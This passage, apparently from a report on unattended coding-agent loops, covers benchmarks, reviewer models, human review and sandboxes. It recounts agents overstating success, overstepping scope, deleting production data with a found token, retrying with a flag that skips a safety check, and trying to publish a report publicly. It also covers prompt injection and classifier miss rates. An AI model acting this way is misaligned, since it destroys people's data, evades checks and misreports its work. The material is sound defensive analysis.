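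Agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but at best 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. As the work went on, the agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but couldn't stop old behaviour from breaking.

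This confirms that results on separate tasks are a poor guide to continuous work. But Deng and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026, which newer models have overtaken, and their benchmark doesn't separate the difficulty of extending agent-written code from the effect of hidden mistakes in it. The 38% isn't comparable with BOBA-Bench's 51%, because the 38% measures partial success on tests and the 51% is the share of projects finished.

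In a newer benchmark, the agent extends one feature within a single conversation. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features in four languages. Each feature had two to ten stages, and the agents received no feedback. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features. Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of the features.

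An earlier failure had an even larger effect than in BOBA-Bench. After a successful stage, the agents passed 70.2% of the next stage's new tests, but after a failed one they passed only 22.6%. Some of this gap must come from features that are hard at every stage, since the agents weren't also tested on the same stages starting from working code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, even though it was still in the conversation where it had made it.

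Regressions were rare, however. Only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked had lost something that worked before, whereas regressions were the largest single cause of first failures in BOBA-Bench. Having the earlier conversation may have helped Wang and colleagues' agents remember what to preserve, which would fit the Cleo case. But the study also used shorter sequences, averaging 3.6 stages, and counted regressions differently, so this explanation is a guess.

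All three benchmarks score code by tests, but code can pass every test and still become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) also measures how verbose and badly structured a program gets as an agent keeps extending it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures how well later agents can work on top of accepted agent-written changes. BOBA-Bench found little such harm in verified code, but its comparison with the developers' code covered at most 14 earlier requests, and an overnight loop can run through far more.

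## Review by a second model and by people

A program can pass every test and still have a confusing booking page, code that the next developer can't follow, or a feature nobody wanted. Only a reviewer will find these faults, and a reviewer may also notice a requirement that nobody turned into a check. In an unattended loop the reviewer has to be a model, and the simplest choice is the agent that wrote the code.

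### Why agents overrate their own work

Agents are poor judges of their own code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of sizeable changes to real projects. A fresh instance of the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. This reviewer could search the project but couldn't run code.

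| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

This seems to happen partly because a finished patch looks convincing. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the browser qutebrowser. An instance that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because an agent might get the exact name of the Chromium setting wrong (qutebrowser is built on Chromium). An instance that saw the patch estimated 82% because the logic looked sound, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before any code existed separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

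Agents also get more feedback on coding errors than on bad decisions. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that returns an error for a misspelled field name but accepts a bad business decision. In one case the agent made up a rule to store damaged LED boards in the fridge, and its code ran without an error. The agent reported success almost every time, whether or not its work was correct. The paper attributes this partly to training, in which code that runs usually counts as a success.

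Having a different model review the code removes only part of the bias. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than another company's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence in every pairing. In BOBA-Bench, Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models' wrong code.

Changing the reviewers' instructions helps somewhat. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For a patch to the Open Library website, the ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another function would drop the patch's new field from the output, and rightly gave it 25%. Across the experiment, the share of failing patches that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, while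 the price of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount, so GPT got no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for the incorrect patches, but that difference could again be due to chance.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness built around a separate reviewer. Its engineer had found it much harder to make an agent critical of its own work than to make a second agent sceptical.

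The first experiments were in web design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. The engineer gave both agents four criteria: design quality, originality, craft (such as spacing and contrast) and functionality. The evaluator also got worked examples with scores. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique, and the generator then revised the page. This took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

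Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one, so a loop of this kind should keep every version. The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs. The phrase "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a common look.

For whole applications, the engineer added a third agent, a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator builds one feature from the specification at a time. Before writing code, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For a booking page, one line of the agreement might read "a membership bought on 31 January shows 28 February as its renewal date". The agreement for one part of a game program had 27 such criteria.

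When the feature is ready, the evaluator clicks through the running program like a user and also tests the server and the database. It scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the feature fails and the generator gets a written account of the faults. Separate minimums prevent a high score for visual design from making up for broken functionality, as it could in an average.

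### A game maker and an audio workstation

The engineer tried the harness on a one-sentence request for a program in which users draw characters, build levels and play the resulting game. Opus 4.5 did the job once alone and once with the full harness, and the harness run cost over 20 times as much.

The single agent's program looked about right, but when the engineer pressed play, the characters appeared on the screen and didn't respond to the keyboard. The code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The harness produced a specification with 16 features and a program whose game worked, but the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall it couldn't jump over blocked the rest of the level.

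The harness produced a playable game and the single agent didn't, which is a big improvement. But each was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged both results. The comparison also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the single agent had no planner and worked from a one-sentence prompt. Nobody tested running the single agent twenty times, for about the same price as one harness run, and keeping the best result.

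The second build was an audio workstation for recording and mixing music in the browser. It used Opus 4.6, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator reviewed the whole program after the generator had finished, instead of checking each feature as before. Its first report was positive about the design but listed core functions that existed only as pictures. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After a round of repairs, the record button still switched on and off without capturing any sound, and users still couldn't split a clip.

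These gaps resemble the placeholders Huntley's agents kept leaving in his compiler. They remained even though the generator had tested the program before handing it over. The final version was far from professional, but the engineer could make a short song with it. There was no run without an evaluator for comparison. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. It took several rounds of this to get reasonable grades, and bugs still survived in parts of the program that the evaluator hadn't explored thoroughly.

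The evaluator's value also depends on the model it checks. Opus 4.5 was near its limits on these applications, and the evaluator caught problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably alone, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for those. It still helped with the parts that were hard for Opus 4.6.

### Why this evaluator seems to work when others don't

All this is hard to reconcile with BOBA-Bench, where models that judged finished code were right only 53% of the time. Those reviewers also ran code, so running the program may not explain why Anthropic's evaluator did better. Cuadron and Gupta report that the reviewers' own tests exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and that counting only those reviews changed none of the acceptance and rejection rates by more than two points.

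Running code helps only if the reviewer knows what the correct result should be. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites, depending on the model. A reviewer that misreads the specification can write tests that repeat the mistake, just as an author can. A record button that records nothing is much easier to judge, because anyone who clicks it knows what should happen.

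Agreeing on criteria in advance may also have helped. The BOBA-Bench reviewers had a specification, but they didn't consider what to test until they had the finished code. Anthropic's evaluator agreed to a list of criteria before any code was written, so the code couldn't influence the list. This wouldn't protect against a misunderstanding that both agents shared when they made the list.

Tuning probably helped, since it brought the engineer's own judgement into the prompt. But the tuned evaluator may simply have become harsher, like GPT in the bug-hunting experiment. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the evaluator rejected good work, which Anthropic doesn't report.

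The most likely explanation is that the defects in Anthropic's programs were easier to find. The programs' authors had missed every mistake in BOBA-Bench, and Anthropic's generator had also missed the defects in its own programs, but some of those defects were entire missing features. The two groups also measured different things. An evaluator that finds five real faults in an application is useful even if it misses another twenty, whereas the BOBA-Bench score counts every mistake the reviewer missed and every correct program it rejected.

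Nobody has tested Anthropic's tuned evaluator on code whose hidden faults are known, so we can only guess how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to use a second model to look for missing features and broken screens, but not to treat its approval as proof that the code is correct.

### Independent observation in a spreadsheet agent

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) counted what a review step caught and missed. Dastidar works for Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and evaluated Leni's own product. The tasks involved spreadsheets, but the same review step would work for code.

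A large model edits a workbook and saves it. LibreOffice, an office suite, then recalculates every formula, and separate software reads the values back. A small model trained for the purpose checks them against the task. If it flags a discrepancy, the large model repairs it and the small model checks again. The separate reading matters because the tool that writes the formulas doesn't compute them, so the large model can save a formula without reading its result.

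On 400 tasks, the full system scored 91.25%, which is 11 points above the published score of the large model alone. Better prompts and scaffolding accounted for 9.5 of those points and the review loop for only 1.5, or six tasks. The loop ran on 397 tasks, and the final count was as follows:

| | Workbook was right | Workbook was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved it | 357 | 32 |
| Reviewer flagged it | 0 | 8, of which 6 were repaired |

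The reviewer caught only a fifth of the errors, but it raised no false alarms. Dastidar gives a formula for when such a loop is worthwhile. If a step is right with probability p, the reviewer catches a share c of errors, and the model repairs a share r of those. The reviewer also wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and a share b of those needless repairs breaks something. The probability that the step is right after review is

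p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here p is about 0.9, c is 0.2, r is 0.75 and f is zero, which gives a gain of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points.

With a strict reviewer, the same formula can give a loss. Suppose 90 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 53 of them but also rejects 530 correct ones, roughly GPT-6 Astra's rates in BOBA-Bench. If the agent repairs 30% of the errors caught, it fixes 16 submissions. That gain disappears if 3% of the needless repairs to correct submissions break something. In BOBA-Bench, the share of needless repairs that broke something was below 3% in a continuous conversation but above 3% in fresh ones, so a loop that resets its context could end up with worse code than it would have without the reviewer.

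Dastidar also had the large model check its own workbooks in place of the small one, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. He takes this as evidence that the observer's independence matters. The result is suggestive, but the difference is four tasks out of 400 in single runs, and two full runs of the unchanged system had disagreed on 11 tasks, mostly because of server failures in the first. The small model was also trained for this job, which could equally explain the result. Dastidar acknowledges this and says the missing test would use a large model from another company as the reviewer.

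The researcher has a reason to find that the product's parts work, because the product is for sale. His main result, though, is that the advertised checking step adds little, and he also revises down a score the company had published earlier for another benchmark. The model weights and the training data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study in full.

### Human review runs out

If a second model misses most subtle mistakes, the obvious remedy is for people to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a software company produced far more code than before. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it is merged.

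The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. In their more cautious estimate, He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI. The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
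|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased even though the share of pull requests that people commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on about 39 and left 11 without any human review. If the shares refer to the same period, there were 310 pull requests by April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. People commented on about 65 of those 310 and left 99 without human review, nine times as many as before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

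The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which he and colleagues reasonably consider evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers only undo the faulty changes they notice, and this measure doesn't capture whether code has become harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, so others may not see the same growth.

At this company, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to the merge, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

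Open-source projects show even less visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% and visible human participation in 16%. A change that a maintainer reads and merges without comment counts as unreviewed, so the true share of changes that a person looked at is higher.

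People seem to take part in agents' pull requests about as often as in those by humans. In projects that had both, the rates were 30% and 31%. But 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix the lint failure", compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans. A manager who counts comments as a sign of oversight will count these instructions too.

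Review by another person is least common among developers whose work is closer to an unattended loop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the share reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

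### What a reviewer should see in the morning

After an overnight run, a reviewer could face thirty commits and a log of several million tokens. The changed lines alone don't show the reasons behind them, and reading the whole log would take days. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested options between these two. The researchers counted how many of 882 known concerns model reviewers raised when examining 339 changes written by agents.

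| What the reviewer had besides the project and the changed lines | Concerns found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full log of the agent's work | 25.9% |
| Only the agent's messages | 29.0% |
| A map of the work with links to the evidence | 30.4% |

The full log helped in only four of the six set-ups. The agent's messages did nearly as well as the map and used fewer tokens. The messages are useful because they contain assumptions that a reviewer can test. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into objects, and wrote that its new function would still apply users' own conversion rules. The reviewer registered a rule that always returns 999, ran the new function and got 1, which showed that the function had ignored the rule.

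Even the best reviewers missed about 70% of the concerns, which a model had listed by comparing each change with a reference solution. No people took part as reviewers, but people have less time to read logs than models do, so they probably need a short account of the work even more.

For the date library, the loop could leave a note like this:

```text
Goal: 30 date functions. Finished: 28. Stopped: budget.
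Clean copy of the last commit: all 212 tests pass.
Tests changed or removed: 1 (add_months, 31 January).
Assumed: one month after 31 January is 28 February.
  Nothing in specs/ covers this.
Reviewer's open complaint: error messages are inconsistent.
Nobody checked: time zones, dates before 1900.
```

A script should fill in the test results and the list of changed tests, since agents overrate their own work. The agent can supply the assumptions, each with a link to the code and the test that support it. The reviewer should start with the changed test, because a weakened test could make all the other results worthless. The reviewer should then decide about 31 January, which only a person who knows the customers can do. Using the program for ten minutes after that may reveal more than another hour of reading.

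A good note shortens each review but doesn't add reviewers. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, and to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. Generated documentation might qualify, but a change to how the shop charges its customers shouldn't. For changes that need human review, the loop should produce no more than people can read. Dex's loop stays within this limit by offering one small change each morning.

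## Permission boundaries outside the agent

Reviewing the work in the morning is too late to prevent some kinds of damage. A reviewer can reject a bad commit, but can't bring back a deleted database or take back a password that the agent posted on a public website. Preventing such damage requires limits that apply while the loop is running.

A developer can tell an agent in its prompt not to touch production, the live system that customers use. She can also withhold the production password from the agent. This creates a permission boundary, a limit that software or access rights enforce and the agent can't change.

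### "Do not touch production"

An instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly, still has it in the context window and gives it more weight than the goal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agents misinterpreting instructions, adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. An agent can also mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and could then damage production without recognising that an instruction against doing so applied.

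*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless task requires, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings nobody mentioned. It covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and about 7,500 runs. In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the prompt left this out. Every loop prompt should therefore state the scope clearly. But the paper concludes that agents match the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits of the task, so they may miss any limit the developer left out.

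The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents with permissive defaults, including Claude Code and Codex, overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

Compaction can remove even a clear instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The researchers took 20 conversations past the point of compaction and continued each in five ways. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents made unauthorised deletions in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the approval rule was missing from the summary. The experiment used one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but stronger models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks with three rules to follow.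 On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. The agents kept the goal and their progress because they could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

One remedy is to keep the rules separate from the summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average, while extracting the constraints and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. Huntley's loop already has some of this protection because every run begins by reading the same prompt, but an overnight `/goal` session is more exposed to losing constraints.

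An agent may also ignore a rule it has been given in order to reach its goal. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check blocked a deployment, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a login failed, it searched for a token, which programs use like a password. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

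Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but the wording the agent later quoted mentioned only Git commands. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That account fits the events, but it's weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

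Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane complained that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but admits that the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. However, none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists covers only web addresses, so Crane had a point about limiting tokens to particular operations.

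PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

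The agent made this mistake during an ordinary task, not an overnight loop, but a loop gives an agent more chances to make it. Narrower token permissions, delayed deletion or storing the token out of the agent's reach would each have prevented the immediate loss, whatever the agent's reasoning.

### Files, processes and network addresses

Coding agents can ask permission before they run a command, but nobody is there to answer when a loop runs overnight, so many published loops turn the prompts off. Carlini's compiler loop starts Claude Code with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and he warns readers to run it in a container, not on their own machine. One of his agents accidentally stopped every shell process it could reach, including its own loop. On a laptop, the same command could also have interrupted the developer's other work.

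With the prompts off, the environment has to provide the protection. The first of several layers covers files and processes. The operating system enforces it through a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced, lets shell commands change the project folder but nothing outside it, so a mistaken delete command cannot wipe the developer's home folder. The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts.

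But that built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools and any connected external tools run outside it, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for fully unattended work. A developer can instead run the whole harness inside a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it has its own kernel.

All these arrangements leave the project itself open to damage, because the agent has to be able to change it. The writable folders may also include settings that the harness will load in the next run, so the agent could weaken that run's limits by changing them. Anthropic's sandbox software blocks changes to some of these files, and its documentation tells users to block the others. On Linux, the software lists the protected files at the start of the session, so the list may not cover projects that the agent creates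 later. Anthropic therefore advises checking the writable folders after an unattended run. It is simpler to keep the loop's prompt, script and settings outside any folder the agent can change.

Network limits need a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved addresses. It prevents the agent from sending a secret to an unknown server or downloading a program from one. File and network limits depend on each other because an agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to get around the network limits.

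A list of approved addresses doesn't block inappropriate messages to those addresses. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A network rule would have stopped this only if the site wasn't on the list, and many loops need such a site for their normal work. AI agents reached outside systems without authorization in 2026, some of them during misconfigured tests. Before leaving a loop to run unattended overnight for the first time, a developer should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the request fails.

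### Credentials and repository rights

The service that issues a credential enforces the credential's limits. A database can give the agent an account with read-only access to one table, so a mistaken delete command will fail even if it gets past the other layers. Choosing the right scope is difficult. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

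Even narrow credentials are safer out of the agent's reach. Anthropic keeps tokens outside the sandbox for its hosted agents because relying on narrow scope alone assumes the company can predict what a model could do with a limited token. When an agent uses an external tool, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. The agent can use the service but can't copy the token or leave it in a file that a later run could read. The agent can still make harmful requests that the token allows, so narrow scope is still necessary.

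Repository permissions decide which code the agent can change on the shared server. In Claude Code's web version, a proxy allows the agent to push (send commits to the server) only to the branch set for the session, and adds the real GitHub token after checking the push. The hosting service can also protect the main branch, so that nobody can overwrite its history or add code without a pull request. These rules prevent an agent's mistakes from destroying colleagues' work.

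The agent can still put bad code on its own branch, and many projects automatically run tests on every new branch. If those test jobs can access production passwords, so can any code the agent writes. Developers should remove these passwords from the jobs that handle the agent's branch.

### Money, merges and deployment

A spending limit should be set on the account that pays for the model, not only in the harness, because a fault in the harness can stop it from enforcing its own budget, as happened with OpenAI's early goals. A cap at the model provider stops a stuck loop from running up charges all weekend. It doesn't ensure that the loop spends the money well, and it doesn't cover servers the agent rents from a cloud company.

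The final layer controls what reaches customers. A repository can refuse to merge a pull request until someone other than its author approves it, and a deployment system can require a person to approve each release. These rules can't ensure that the reviewer has read the code, but they are useful because teams often merge agents' work without a recorded review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 merged pull requests by agents in May and June 2026 and found no human reviewer for 44.3%. The sample is small, but the result fits the findings of Duma and colleagues.

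Some mistakes will get through every layer, so it also helps if people can undo them. A 48-hour delay before deletion lets people cancel a mistaken deletion if they notice it in time, even if nobody predicted the mistake. Backups should be kept separately, where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

### A nightly loop that upgrades dependencies

Suppose the online shop depends on eighty libraries written by other people. These dependencies often get new versions, and the developer wants a loop to upgrade one of them every night. The agent picks an outdated library, reads its release notes, changes the version number, fixes any code the new version breaks, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

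In this job the agent runs strangers' code, because some libraries run a script during installation and the tests run the library itself. Release notes also come from strangers, and an attacker could plant instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. A sandbox with no valuable credentials limits the damage in both cases.

The developer could set these limits:

| | The loop may | If it requests more |
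|---|---|---|
| Read | Read the project and the libraries' public release notes | Customer data and other projects aren't in the sandbox, so the request fails |
| Write | Change source code and the list of library versions in a fresh copy | The operating system refuses changes to tests, build settings or the loop's own files |
| Contact | Reach the model provider, a read-only copy of the library registry and the release-note sites | The proxy refuses and logs the address for the developer |
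| Publish | Push one branch and open one pull request a night | The Git proxy refuses any other push, and the agent has no credentials for the live shop |

One night, the agent tries to upgrade the library that handles card payments. The new version's tests contact a server that isn't on the list, and the proxy rejects the request. Nobody is awake to decide whether the address is safe, so the run should record the rejected request, leave the library at its old version and end as blocked. In the morning, the developer looks up the address. If it belongs to the payment company's test service, she can add it to the list, and the next night's run will get further.

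If an upgrade needs a change to a test, the agent can describe the change in its report and leave it to the developer. That delays the upgrade by a day, which is acceptable for a loop that handles one library a night.

The outer script has to recognise a blocked run, or one agent after another could hit the same refusal until morning.

### A person, a rule or a classifier

The developer could write down the limits for this loop in advance because it does much the same thing every night. A loop with more varied work will need a person, a fixed rule or a model to decide whether to allow actions that nobody foresaw.

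Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, but someone who has approved fifty in a row may approve the next without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

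The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Users look more closely at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. It therefore makes sense to ask the developer to approve the plan in the evening and the merge in the morning, instead of a hundred commands in between.

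A fixed rule gives the same result no matter how many commands it has checked. For example, a rule can allow `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and refuse pushes to the main branch. But many rules check only the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows nearly anything, because the agent can put any code into a Python program.

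A classifier is a model that judges actions before they happen. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and changes inside the project go ahead without one, and most other actions go to the classifier after the fixed rules are applied. A fast yes-or-no check leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier evaluates it again with reasoning. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it towards approval. It also doesn't get tool output, which might contain planted instructions.

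Codex has a similar feature. Its sandbox allows ordinary work, and a second agent reviews only requests to cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, though not its hidden reasoning.

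Here are the published error rates:

| Who decided, and on what | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one planted command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier, the same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier, real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code's classifier, ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
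| Codex's reviewer, synthetic dangerous actions and real requests | 9.7% | About 0.9% |

The 17% miss rate in the third row comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's history. If a loop attempted one such action a month, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would let about two a year through.

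The ambiguous requests come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about everyday operations tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. They varied how clearly the user specified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. An important reason was that it doesn't send file edits inside the project to the classifier.

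The 81% figure comes from unclear cases that the researchers chose, and a model did most of the labelling, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that auto mode approves in normal use. But an overnight loop is likely to encounter unclear cases, and the operator isn't there to explain what she meant. She can make these cases rarer by naming the exact branches, jobs and files in the prompt.

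OpenAI measured Codex's refusal rate on real requests that users had approved. If those users approved requests as readily as Anthropic's users did, some of the refusals may have been correct. The 9.7% figure comes from synthetic cases, and neither company's results show how its system would perform on the other's cases.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap, and a model graded the harm. Both companies also sell the products they tested. Even so, the evidence against routine approval by a tired person is fairly strong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production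 themselves.

In a loop, what happens after a refusal also matters. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the process if the session is running unattended. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The outer script should then treat the run as blocked. If it starts a new run instead, the count resets to zero and the agent gets another set of attempts.

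### When the boundary is too tight

Giving a loop as few permissions as possible can block ordinary work. For example, a loop that is denied access to a harmless file at midnight can sit idle until morning.

People also respond to constant interruptions by removing the boundary, and a strict policy they bypass protects them less than a looser one they leave on. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated Codex users switched to full access or wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizeable minority allowed every command that starts with `python`, and one person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without its protections. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

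Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that most permission prompts are avoidable. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% internally. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval. These figures measure how often people are interrupted, and the companies used different comparisons, so the figures don't show which product is safer.

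OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first if too many harmless actions need review. The developer can add a scratch folder to the writable locations or allow the exact command that runs the tests. For the dependency loop, she could watch a few runs during the day, note every refused request and allow only those the job needs. After a week, refusals at night should be rare enough that she will read each one.

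### The code leaves the sandbox

A permission boundary limits the damage an agent can do while it works, but doesn't ensure that its code is correct. For example, the agent might upgrade a payment library to a version that rounds refunds differently. It could do this without reading a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden address, and if no test covers refunds, every check would pass.

After the merge, the code the agent wrote runs on the shop's live server with permission to move customers' money. It is now outside the sandbox, and none of the limits on the loop apply. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, calls the thought of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified a real concern. His own agents worked in isolation, but the compiler they wrote still mistranslated programs.

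## What repeated runs cost

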